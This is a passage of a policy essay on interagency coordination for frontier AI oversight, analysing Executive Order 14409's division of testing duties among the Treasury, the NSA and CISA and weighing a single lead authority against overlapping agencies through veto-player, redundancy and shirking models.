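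OMB also reviews rules that remove regulation on a shorter timetable, which it introduced in October 2025, according to Regulation Writers. The National Law Review reports that agencies can also presume such rules are exempt from certain consultation requirements in other executive orders. So BIS could probably get a rule that loosened controls on AI models through the White House faster than one that tightened them.

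OIRA's procedure is meant for regulations, but much of the safety guidance for frontier models is voluntary. A voluntary NIST testing framework may never go through such a formal review, although officials may still circulate it informally.

### How officials clear a presidential order

Executive orders don't go through OIRA's regulatory review. President Kennedy's *Executive Order 11030* (Office of the Federal Register, 1962) sets out the formal route for them. The agency proposing an order sends the draft to OMB's director with a letter explaining its purpose. If the director approves, the attorney general checks its form and legality, and the Office of the Federal Register then looks for clerical errors before the draft goes to the president. If OMB's director or the attorney general disapproves, the draft can still go to the president, but only with a statement of the reasons for disapproval.

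Other departments aren't mentioned in that sequence, but OMB customarily asks them for comments. Officials often argue over the exact wording, and a draft commonly goes through at least three versions and three rounds of comments, according to Richards. The president sees a memo on any remaining disagreements before deciding whether to sign.

Bale, a former OMB official, draws on experience to describe the process in *A Norm Restored?*. The sponsor of an order "has the pen", meaning that it writes the first draft and has considerable freedom to accept or reject comments. An agency may reply that it lacks the money to carry out the draft, that a statute forbids it, or that the draft gives part of its jurisdiction to another agency. If the objection is serious, OMB's lawyers arrange a meeting of senior officials from the agencies concerned. The lawyers try to stay neutral, but an official with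 close ties to the president may win against a less influential colleague.

The sponsor and the White House decide how much weight to give an objection to a draft order, so an objection is weaker than a negative opinion in the Commission.

The White House can also skip the process. Executive Order 11030 sets no penalty for ignoring it, and presidents have issued important orders without following it. During the first Trump administration, White House staff drafted the 2017 travel ban without sending it to OMB, Bale reports, and OMB's career officials later learned about many orders only after publication. President Biden restored the older practice. It isn't publicly known whether Executive Order 14409 went through the full procedure. It had at least two drafts, since President Trump withdrew one in May after objecting to its possible effects on American developers.

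### Executive Order 14409, phrase by phrase

Section 2 of the order mostly concerns defending computer systems, and section 3 concerns frontier models. The two sections divide responsibility among the Treasury, the NSA and CISA differently.

| Task | Who must act | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Set up the vulnerability clearinghouse (section 2(d)) | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
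| Create the cyber tests and the voluntary access scheme (section 3) | Treasury, War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director), science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) |
| Make the "determination" about covered models (section 3(a)) | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others in the Department of War |

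The Treasury leads the clearinghouse and can overrule the NSA and CISA after hearing them. All three are in charge of the tests and the access scheme. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) describes the clearinghouse as a task for all three, but the text in the Federal Register gives it to the Treasury.

Section 3 names three cabinet secretaries who "shall" do the work within 60 days of the date of the order, which makes it a duty. Two of them must act "through" the head of an agency, so the Secretary of War can't give the job to another part of the Pentagon without departing from the text. The Treasury secretary has no such restriction.

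The three must act "in consultation with" the Chief of Staff, the science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce. Commerce takes part "through" NIST's director, which gives the testing centre a way to contribute, but the order doesn't require anyone to consult BIS.

The next phrase, "in coordination with other agencies, as appropriate", is the only basis for Energy or the FTC to take part in section 3, because the order never mentions either agency. The order doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. Presumably the three lead departments do, and they could decide that no other agency needs to be involved.

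Section 3(a) directs the three to create "a classified benchmarking process" for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It does not address biology, chemistry or a model's tendency to deceive its users, so a model could be very dangerous in one of those areas and still not count as covered.

The same paragraph tells the departments to determine "the threshold" at which a model becomes a covered frontier model, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but the order doesn't expressly say who applies it to a particular model. Lawyers have generally taken it to mean that the director decides which models qualify. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), for example, says the NSA makes the final decision on whether a model meets the threshold. The Federation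 of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director both sets the threshold and applies it.

The director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and, "as appropriate", others in the Department of War. The director doesn't have to consult Commerce or the Treasury, although Commerce's centre has been testing frontier models since 2024 and the Treasury shares responsibility for creating the tests. The NSA could still ask either department for its opinion.

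Section 3(b) describes a scheme that the departments must design "with AI developers". A developer "would be able to" ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The 30 days of access are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still meet the order's terms. The government must also protect the developer's secrets.

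Under section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress says the letter to Anthropic starkly contradicts this promise. That criticism is fair as a description of policy, but legally the clause only prevents officials from using section 3 as the basis for a licence requirement, and Commerce used an export law that section 5 leaves untouched. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes another tension in the order, which rules out mandatory licensing but creates the kind of government test that a licensing system would need.

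Section 5 makes the work subject to available funding and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, which limits what anyone can do if the departments fall short. A developer couldn't sue the government for keeping a model for 40 days, nor could a safety group sue over a missed deadline. An official did announce in August that the still unpublished access scheme was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026).

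### What the order leaves unsettled

Outside experts disagree on who leads the work under section 3. The Brennan Center thinks the order relies on the Treasury to lead because the administration has cut CISA heavily. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the testing process as led by the NSA. The order's text gives the three departments equal standing, except that the NSA's director determines which models are covered.

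Suppose the NSA wants 30 days to test every covered model, while the Treasury wants 10 because banks are waiting to use the models to find security flaws in their own systems. CISA doesn't mind how long the tests take but wants to share the results with power companies, while the NSA wants to keep them classified. The NSA director's special authority covers neither dispute, so none of the three agencies has a clear right to go ahead without the others.

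The order provides no way to break the deadlock. The National Cyber Director could bring the three together, but under section 3 that office is only consulted and can't decide the dispute. In practice, the dispute would go up to the White House Chief of Staff or the president. That could be quick if the president cared about the answer. Executive Order 12866 does specify this last step for disputes over regulations.

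It's also unclear what happens if testing goes badly or isn't finished in time. The Brennan Center points out that if the 30 days run out before the NSA has finished, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, though it would risk legal and financial retaliation. Arnold & Porter adds that the order doesn't specify any consequences for refusing to take part, so agencies could try to create their own incentives.

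The order also doesn't connect the NSA's tests with Commerce's power to act on them. The NSA doesn't have to tell BIS what it finds, and BIS can send a letter without waiting for the NSA. A developer could give the government a full 30 days of access, hear no objection and still receive an export directive on the day of release. The NSA could also find a serious problem in a model without BIS knowing about it.

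The order also leaves the choice of trusted partners open, with no criteria for who qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. It also wants federally funded research centres, which already work for the Pentagon, to check the standards behind the NSA's tests, since nobody outside the government can currently catch a mistake in them. Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

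## The case for giving one authority the lead

Executive Order 14409 puts three departments in charge of the same tests and doesn't specify which one prevails if they disagree. People who want a lead authority argue that arrangements like this are bound to cause trouble, because every extra body the drafters must consult adds waiting time, a chance of an objection and another party to share the blame. Since frontier AI models change faster than such a process can finish, they think one body should draft the safety guidance, listen to the others and then decide.

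### What ten consultees cost

Suppose ten departments each take ten days on average to review a draft. Assume that their reply times follow an exponential distribution, in which most replies come fairly quickly and a few take much longer, and that one department's speed has no effect on another's. If the draft goes to one department after another, the drafters can expect to wait 100 days. If all ten review it at once, the drafters wait only for the slowest. The first reply takes a day on average because any of the ten could send it. The next takes another 10/9 of a day, and so on until a single department is left, which takes ten more days on average:

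10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 days

Consulting more departments also adds much less delay when they review in parallel. Going from ten departments to twenty adds 100 days if they review in sequence, but only about seven if they review in parallel.

The Commission sends a draft to all its departments at the same time, so 29 days is the better estimate for one round there. Its deadline of ten working days (two weeks) shortens the wait further, because departments that haven't replied by then are taken to agree. Under the same assumptions, there is only about a 6% chance that all ten would reply in time. Without such a rule, the three rounds of comments that a US presidential order commonly goes through would take almost three months at 29 days each.

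A clause is less likely to survive when more bodies can reject it. If ten bodies must each accept a clause, and each does so independently with probability 0.9, the clause survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A guideline with twenty such clauses would keep about seven of them. The result depends heavily on how likely each body is to agree. The clause's chance of survival rises to 90% if each body accepts it with probability 0.99, and falls to 11% if that probability is 0.8.

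This calculation also assumes independence, which is unlikely to hold exactly. If all ten departments disliked the same clauses, 90% of clauses would survive. If each disliked a different tenth of the text, none would survive. Departments that answer to the same president may be closer to the first case, and departments with opposing missions may be closer to the second. Delays can also share a cause, such as a summer holiday, which brings the average parallel wait closer to ten days but leaves the average sequential wait at 100.

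More importantly, the 0.35 figure applies to concurrence, so the argument holds only if consultation works like a veto, as it sometimes does in Brussels and Washington.

The loss of accountability is harder to quantify. Scharpf (1988) observed in *The Joint-Decision Trap* that when governments decide jointly, voters' frustration has little effect because nobody is clearly responsible for the result. If ten departments handle a safety guideline and it comes out late, each can blame the others.

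### Why departments settle for less

The arithmetic treats departments as accepting or rejecting clauses at random. Research on West German ministries in the 1970s gives a more realistic account. Ministries usually designed their proposals to avoid objections from one another, because the cabinet was generally unwilling to act while they disagreed (Scharpf and Mohr 1994, *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*). Political scientists call this "negative coordination". Each department checks a draft only for harm to its own interests, and no one has to ask whether a different draft would serve everyone better.

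Looking for that better draft is called "positive coordination", and it takes far more work. If ten departments have two options each, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations to compare and 45 pairs of departments that might argue over who gains. Under negative coordination, the drafting department only has to check with the other nine, so busy officials understandably prefer it.

Hustedt and Seyfried (2016) surveyed European Commission officials about climate policy and found the same pattern. If it holds for AI guidelines too, comparing the first draft with the final one will miss some of the dilution. For example, DG CONNECT might leave a strict testing requirement out of its first draft because it expects the industry department to object.

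A more serious problem, Scharpf's "joint-decision trap", arises when central decisions require the direct agreement of all or nearly all member governments. Scharpf studied programmes that the West German federal government ran jointly with the states, and saw the same pattern in the European Community, the EU's predecessor. The results tended to be worse than a single government with similar resources could have achieved.

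If members who can't agree are free to act separately, a failed negotiation does little damage. In an established joint system, however, failure usually leaves the old policy in place, even if circumstances have changed so much that it no longer works. The members may also have lost the power to deal with the problem on their own. Such a system is a trap because the people who could change it do better by keeping their vetoes.

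German education reform shows how the need for broad agreement can delay and weaken a policy. The first drafts of a national education plan were ambitious, but the plan needed the agreement of nine of the eleven state premiers. Negotiators repeatedly weakened it while public enthusiasm and money ran out, and they abandoned it in 1982. Other ministries concluded that they should avoid open fights, and began to seek near-unanimity even where the law allowed a majority to decide.

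Unlike German states, which have their own voters, government departments usually share a superior. Scharpf accepts that seeking consensus can work well when someone has the formal power to decide without it. *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (Scharpf, 1993) argues that negotiators are more likely to find solutions that benefit everyone when they work within a hierarchy or an established network of cooperation. The Commission can settle a dispute by majority vote, and an American president can overrule a cabinet secretary. AI guidance is therefore most likely to fall into the trap when those superiors don't care enough to step in.

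### Why the number of vetoes isn't everything

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) gives a more general account of the same problem. A "veto player" is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change current policy. The "winset" is the set of policies that could replace the current one because enough players prefer them. When every player must agree, adding another can shrink the winset but never enlarge it. The winset also tends to shrink as the players' preferences move further apart.

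Suppose the government currently tests each model for 20 days, and the NSA and the Treasury can each veto a change. The NSA wants 30 days, the Treasury wants 25, and each prefers whatever is closest to its ideal. Both would accept any period between 20 and 30 days. Giving CISA a veto changes nothing if it wants 28 days, because it would also accept anything in that range. But if Commerce gets a veto and wants 21 days, the longest period every agency would accept is just under 22 days. And if the Treasury wanted 10 days instead of 25, the period would stay at 20, although neither it nor the NSA thinks 20 is right.

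Removing a consultee who agrees with everyone else would save some waiting time but wouldn't make the guidance any bolder. The lead authority also has an advantage as what Tsebelis calls an "agenda setter", because it can choose its preferred option from those the others would accept (the winset). That advantage shrinks as the winset gets smaller.

None of this shows that faster policy change is better, and *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) is deliberately neutral on the question because people who like current policy have good reason to want it to be stable. There may be no guidance yet on a new AI risk, in which case vetoes make it harder to introduce any. Once strict guidance exists, the same vetoes make it harder to loosen.

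### What bargaining changes

Departments can also make deals. Suppose the drafters in the earlier example can settle half of all objections by offering something in return. Each department then accepts a clause with probability 0.95, and the clause survives ten departments about 60% of the time instead of 35%. But if the drafters have to offer a weaker version of the clause itself, the guidance is weakened even when the clause stays in.

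Scharpf and Mohr tested the effect of bargaining in a computer simulation. Each player chose between two options, and each choice had random effects on all the other players. In one version, any player could veto a change that left them worse off. In another, the proposer could compensate the losers. The table gives the average gain for the whole group, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible joint result) to 1 (the best).

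| Number of players | Bad start, vetoes only | Bad start, with compensation | Random start, vetoes only | Random start, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Bargaining helped the smaller groups but made almost no difference with twelve players. When the group began in the worst possible position, most players had something to gain from change and fewer used their vetoes. This suggests that departments may agree on AI guidance more easily after a disaster, when it is too late to prevent it.

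As Scharpf and Mohr acknowledge, the model makes coordination harder than it is in real government, because every player's choice affects everyone else. An agriculture department, for example, probably has no view on most clauses about AI model security. Real departments also can't always compensate each other for agreeing, although they can trade favours on other texts.

### Whether AI moves too fast for this

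Slow agreement between agencies matters most when the technology they oversee changes quickly. Frontier AI runs on a "different clock" from ordinary federal rulemaking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). An OIRA review can last 120 days, but in 2026 fewer than 90 days passed between Anthropic's preview of its Mythos model in April and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 in late June. A rule drafted in response to Mythos could still have been under review when GPT-5.6 came out.

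But some guidance goes out of date faster than the rest. A set of test questions can become too easy within months, while a duty to test a model before release, or to report a serious incident, could stay useful for years. The speed of AI progress is therefore a good reason to let one body update technical tests quickly, but a weaker reason to let it write the lasting rules alone.

### Who wants a single AI authority

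The best-known American proposal came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called on 14 July 2026 for a US-led "Frontier AI Standards Body" modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Both dates come from *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy.

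FINRA, which the industry funds, oversees American brokerage firms. It isn't technically part of the government, but its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which "essentially farms out oversight" to it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Under Hassabis's plan, a board of independent technical experts would review AI models under federal oversight. Industry would pay for the staff and computing power, and the body would work with government agencies and the national laboratories to develop tests for cyber and biological threats. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan, Claims Journal reported.

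The administration's version would answer to the SEC, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Senator Dave McCormick also supports the idea. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes it as an attempt to find a middle way between free markets and direct regulation.

Other proposals would give a government body the lead. In early June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. Under the blueprint, Commerce's testing centre would take the lead in assessing the most capable models before release but could not block them, so developers would still make the release decisions. A few people have proposed creating a US AI regulator by statute, but according to a Lawfare article, most commentators have given too little thought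 to how such a body should work.

The equivalent step in Europe would be to take the AI Office out of DG CONNECT and make it an independent agency. The Digital Omnibus gave the office more enforcement work but left guidelines subject to inter-service consultation. An independent agency would avoid this consultation only if legislators also let it issue guidelines in its own name. EU case law, starting with the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, limits how much discretion EU institutions can give an agency, so the Commission might have to keep the final say on the most important guidelines.

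### Would a new regulator clear the thicket or add to it?

David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump on AI, told G20 ministers in September that a "thicket of laws" already applies to AI. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that he opposed creating a new regulatory body. In July, he had sounded more favourable, saying that the FINRA idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI, according to Fortune. He may have changed position, or may object only to a new government regulator and not to an industry body. The setting may also have mattered, since the United States was pressing other G20 countries not to create their own AI regulators.

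Supporters of a new body can reply that overlapping laws and agencies are the problem they want to solve. Existing law let Commerce force Anthropic to withdraw a model within hours, but it didn't specify in advance which tests the model had to pass. Lawfare describes the FINRA-like body as a replacement for this improvised approach, which neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thinks is working. A lead authority could also settle who speaks for the government. Curi reports that Commerce and the White House science office were competing for influence over AI policy, although a White House spokesperson denied it.

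Sacks's objection still has some force, because creating a new body doesn't remove the old ones. Unless Congress changed the law, Commerce would keep its export powers and the FTC would keep its power to sue. If the ten bodies in the earlier calculation kept their vetoes and the new regulator also had one, a clause's chance of survival would fall from 35% to 31%.

The FINRA model could also involve several approvals. An industry body would write binding rules that the government could approve or change. The SEC now has to send its own significant rules to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. If its approvals of the AI body's rules also had to go to OIRA, a rule could pass through the industry body, the SEC and the White House before taking effect. In early September, the administration was still debating whether to go ahead with the model.

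### Would one body be faster, and no weaker?

The case for a single lead authority depends on its being quicker without doing the job worse. The Anthropic letter is the nearest thing to a test. Commerce acted alone and got results the same day, but another department, if consulted, might have suggested a narrower order on firmer legal ground. One emergency can't prove much about routine guidance, which officials write more slowly, but it shows that a fast decision isn't always a well-judged one.

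A lead authority also has to coordinate its own staff. If Congress moved the government's cyber and biology experts into one agency, they would still disagree about which tests matter most, but they would have the same boss. Finke and Senninger note in *Interdepartmental Coordination* that hierarchy was the sociologist Max Weber's answer to this problem, but that governments consist of several parallel hierarchies of equal rank. Merging agencies creates a bigger hierarchy, but its head can settle an argument quickly only if they know enough to choose between the experts or are willing to guess.

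Industry influence is a risk under either arrangement. With ten departments, a developer that wants to stop a new clause has ten places to look for an ally, and under the earlier assumptions there is a 65% chance that at least one department will object. With a single authority, the developer has only one body to persuade, and the clause survives if that body refuses. But if the developer persuades the single authority, it can get existing safeguards removed as well, and no other agency can veto the change.

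This risk is clearer in the FINRA-like proposals because the industry would pay for its own regulator. The Washington Examiner supports the idea, but a year earlier it published an attack on such bodies as opaque and unaccountable. Praise from Microsoft and OpenAI makes it important who appoints the new body's board and whether the government can reject its rules. The praise doesn't prove that the body would be lenient, since large developers may also want predictable rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry testing body in September but disagreed about who should evaluate models and how often, according to PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026).

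If a single authority, even an honest one, wrongly decides that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, every other agency may rely on that finding. Overlapping agencies might catch the error, which is the main argument for having them. Policy is also less stable under a single decision-maker because, as Tsebelis points out, it changes whenever that person's views change or someone else takes over the job. Developers might then face strict testing under one director and almost none under the next.

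Scharpf and Mohr's simulations suggest a compromise. A lone player who could impose a decision on everyone else often left the group worse off than before. But when two or three of eight players worked out a proposal together, and had to compensate any outsider it harmed, they achieved roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the best possible joint result. They also needed far fewer steps to reach agreement than all eight would have needed negotiating together.

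For frontier AI, the small group might consist of Commerce's testing centre, the NSA and one of the Energy Department's laboratories. They would draft the tests together and then consult the other agencies. They could still deadlock, so someone would need the power to break a tie. The other agencies would also need a deadline for objections, because outsiders in the simulation could block a proposal but couldn't leave it unanswered.

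## The case for several agencies with overlapping duties

People who want several agencies to share AI oversight usually accept that it takes longer. They worry more that a single authority's mistakes might go unnoticed because nobody else is looking closely. They also doubt that one agency can know enough to write safety guidance alone, and they expect developers to win over one agency more easily than several.

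### What no single agency knows

To judge whether a model is dangerous, testers need to know what attackers can already do without it. For cyberattacks, the NSA holds much of that knowledge in classified form. For biological and chemical weapons, the Energy Department's laboratories hold a good deal of it. The FTC's lawyers know how companies mislead customers, and European equality bodies know how to recognize discrimination in an employer's records, both of which a weapons scientist would probably miss.

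Some of these experts' knowledge comes from work they would leave behind if a government moved them all into one agency. The NSA learns about new hacking techniques partly by spying on the people who use them, and the FTC learns about fraud by investigating it. An AI agency that hired their staff would soon have to ask the NSA and FTC about newer techniques and frauds.

Gersen (2013), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, makes a similar argument about financial regulators. Even if the SEC is the best agency to regulate a product, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, may know something useful about it. Giving both agencies authority draws on the knowledge of both. An agency has less reason to keep experts on a subject it has no power over, so the CFTC might have less to offer if the SEC only consulted it.

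An agency's mission also affects what its experts count as a problem. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it might see a model's skill at finding software flaws partly as an asset. CISA, which only does defense, would be more likely to see that skill as a threat.

### Landau's argument for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau began *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an emergency landing he had been through. Something had gone wrong with the plane's rudder, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau thought government could be reliable for the same reason. He argued against administrators who treated all duplication as waste and wanted to give each task to exactly one unit, an arrangement that works only if every unit does its job perfectly.

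Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that engineers can build a system more reliable than any of its parts. It takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability", according to a passage quoted in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk. That means each extra part divides the chance of failure by the same factor.

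Suppose a reviewer misses a serious flaw in a draft testing guideline with probability 0.2. If a second reviewer is equally good and makes mistakes for unrelated reasons, the probability that both miss the flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A third such reviewer lowers it to 0.008. A single reviewer would have to be 25 times less likely to miss the flaw to do as well as all three.

A second reviewer can also show that the first is wrong. Acquisition Talk points out that the US Defense Department was paying over $400 million on average for a rocket launch, and only SpaceX's arrival showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million. Similarly, if two laboratories give the same model very different scores on a chemistry test, officials know that at least one of the scores is misleading. With only one laboratory, they would probably have believed its score.

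Landau's argument supports overlap, where two agencies can do the same job, but not splitting one job between them. Suppose the NSA has to find a dangerous capability and tell Commerce about it, and Commerce then has to act in time. If each of these three steps succeeds nine times in ten, the government stops the model only 73% of the time (0.9³), because no one else can make up for a failure at any step.

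A government also cannot achieve perfect safety by adding reviewers. Sah (1991) notes in *Fallibility in Human Organizations* that making a completely reliable system out of unreliable parts takes an infinite number of them, and therefore an infinite amount of money. Each added reviewer also catches far fewer new flaws than the last. Out of a thousand flaws, the second reviewer in the example catches 160 that the first missed, while a fourth would catch only about six more.

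### When all the reviewers have the same blind spot

Nuclear engineers worry about "common-mode failures", in which one cause disables all the backup systems at once. Reviewers can fail together too. Suppose one flaw in ten is invisible to all three of them, perhaps because the developer's documents leave it out. If each still misses 20% of flaws overall, each must miss about 11% of the visible ones (0.1 ÷ 0.9). The chance that all three miss a given flaw is then:

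0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

This is more than twelve times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared blind spot.

| Number of reviewers | Flaws that all of them miss, if their errors are independent | Flaws that all of them miss, if one in ten is invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

The second reviewer is well worth having, but the third adds very little. Halving the blind spot, to one flaw in twenty, would reduce the share of flaws that three reviewers miss to about 5%, which adding more reviewers could not do. A government that already has two reviewers should therefore usually pay for a new source of information before it hires a third.

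An extra agency can provide different kinds of duplication. Blanken and Lepore distinguish "true redundancy" from "expanded capacity", "portfolio diversification" and "mission overlap" in their work on military planning, *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*. A second AI testing laboratory that takes half of the first one's queue adds capacity, but no model gets a second check. A laboratory that tests the same models by different methods is more like portfolio diversification, and is more likely to detect problems that the first one can't.

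### How many reviewers should have to approve

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject guidance that was fine. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising people who make both kinds of error. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if everyone in the chain approves it. In a "polyarchy", any one of several people can approve a project alone. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, which approve a project if enough members support it.

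Suppose each reviewer approves a flawed guideline with probability 0.2 and rejects a sound one with probability 0.1, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Chance of issuing a flawed guideline | Chance of blocking a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three can approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |

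If all three reviewers must approve, they let through hardly any flawed guidelines but block more than a quarter of the sound ones (1 − 0.9³). A majority vote lets through fewer flawed guidelines than a single reviewer would and also blocks fewer sound ones. Gersen traces this argument for boards and committees to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It works best when members don't all make the same errors.

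The best voting rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose 20 out of every 100 drafts are flawed. Compared with a majority vote, unanimity blocks about two more flawed guidelines and about 19 more sound ones. Unanimity is better only if a flawed guideline does at least ten times as much harm as a missing one, which is probably not true of guidance on documenting training data but might be true of guidance on when developers can safely release a model that can provide detailed information about pathogens.

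Agencies can also look for flaws without having a veto. Under consultation, all three reviewers can object, but the lead authority decides which objections are correct. If it accepts 90% of correct objections and dismisses 80% of mistaken ones, it issues about 11% of flawed drafts and blocks about 5% of sound ones. Both rates are still lower than with one reviewer, though this relies on the lead authority being a fairly good judge of other people's expertise.

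The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, gives agencies a veto for serious cases only. Gersen explains that a council made up mostly of the heads of financial agencies can set aside a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule by a two-thirds vote. Members may vote to do so only if their agency has found that the rule would endanger the banking system or financial stability. An agency that objects must first try in good faith to settle the matter with the Bureau, and must file a petition within ten days of the rule's publication. The council's chair can suspend the rule for up to 90 days in the meantime. A similar arrangement would let the NSA challenge an AI guideline on security grounds without giving it a say over every paragraph.

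The approval rule also determines how far overlap protects against industry influence. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011), a survey of research on the subject, notes that an interest group has to spend more to capture several agencies than one. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of winning over any given agency. If each of three agencies can act alone against the developer's model, the developer must win over all three, and its chance of doing so is less than 3%. If all three must agree before acting, the developer needs to win over only one, and its chance rises to about 66%.

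Both figures depend on the assumption that the agencies are independent. American agencies serve under the same president, so a developer that persuades the White House may not need to persuade anyone else.

### When each agency leaves the work to another

The argument so far depends on reviewers working equally hard no matter who else is reviewing. Ting (2003) drops that assumption in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*. In the model, a political superior chooses how many agencies to assign a task to, and the agencies then choose their policies or how much effort to put in.

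Suppose an agency values finding a flaw at 10 units, and a thorough test costs 4 units and finds the flaw 80% of the time. If the agency works alone, the test has an expected benefit of 8 units, which is more than it costs, so the agency runs the test and misses the flaw 20% of the time.

Now suppose two agencies have the same job, can't see what the other is doing, and don't mind which of them finds the flaw. Testing is worth 4 units to either agency only if the other has at least an even chance of missing the flaw. They reach a balance when each runs the test 62.5% of the time and so finds the flaw half the time (0.625 × 0.8). Both then miss it 25% of the time, which is worse than one agency alone. With three agencies, all of them miss it 35% of the time. If the agencies could agree on who does the work, one would test and the others wouldn't, and the government would miss the flaw 20%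 of the time, the same as with one agency.

Three independent reviewers are worse than one good reviewer only if they shirk so much that each misses more than 58% of flaws. In the example with three agencies, each misses about 71%.

Ting's results, as Gersen summarises them, suggest when to expect this. Overlap does the most harm when agencies already want what their superior wants, because each can rely on the others to do the job. It does more good when the agencies' aims are far from their superior's, because having several agencies brings policy closer to what the superior wants. If the arrangement lasts for years, the threat of closure can make even agencies with different aims compete to please the superior.

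Enforcement has the same weakness. Parts of Dodd-Frank let the SEC and the CFTC enforce each other's rules, which should make enforcement more likely. But cases are expensive, and Gersen points out that each agency may wait for the other to bring one.

For frontier models, CISA is probably the agency most tempted to wait, because it is short of staff and shares the cyber tests with the NSA. Gersen warns that shirking is a particular risk when Congress can see only results and not effort. Outsiders can see very little of either in the testing programme. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Officials could reduce the risk by telling Congress which agency ran which tests, even if they kept the scores secret.

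### Why legislatures create overlaps and holes

Gersen sorts the ways of dividing authority by whether agencies share any of it and whether they cover the whole subject between them.

| | Agencies cover the whole subject | Agencies leave part of it uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Each part belongs to one agency** | Everyone knows who is responsible, but there is no second check | Some risks have one owner and others have none |
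| **Agencies share some parts** | Some risks get a second check, but agencies may disagree | Some risks get a second check and others get no check at all |

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 belongs in the bottom right of the table because it makes three departments responsible for testing cyber capabilities and nobody responsible for testing biological ones. The boundaries between agencies' authority are also often unclear. Gersen observes that when people can't tell whether two agencies both have authority over something, they often can't tell whether either does.

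A legislature may have good reasons to leave agencies with overlapping duties. Overlap brings in more expertise, and it can also make agencies compete. An agency that might lose some of its duties to a better-informed rival has a reason to train its staff, and vague boundaries can encourage agencies to learn about a new subject so that they can claim it. But this works only if someone is prepared to take work away from an agency that does it badly, which Congress rarely does. A president can reassign a task in a new executive order, so the threat of losing work is more believable for the cyber tests than for export controls, which rest on a statute.

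Overlap can also result from old compromises. Interest groups prefer different agencies at different times, and Congress often adds a new programme without abolishing the previous one. Doran argues in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* that Congress usually doesn't think about overlap. Its committees cover overlapping subjects and each wants its own programmes, which helps explain why the government had more than 100 programmes for surface transport and 82 for improving teacher quality in 2011. Doran sees some benefit in this committee system because it also encourages legislators to specialise and learn more.

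If Doran is right, agencies that share a task would make different mistakes only by coincidence. Someone has to check whether they do, particularly since overlap also burdens companies. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, studied public-private partnerships in China and found that overlapping bodies raised contractors' compliance costs. Contractors have to comply anyway, but an AI developer in a voluntary scheme can drop out rather than go through another round of tests.

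### Which tests of frontier models are independent

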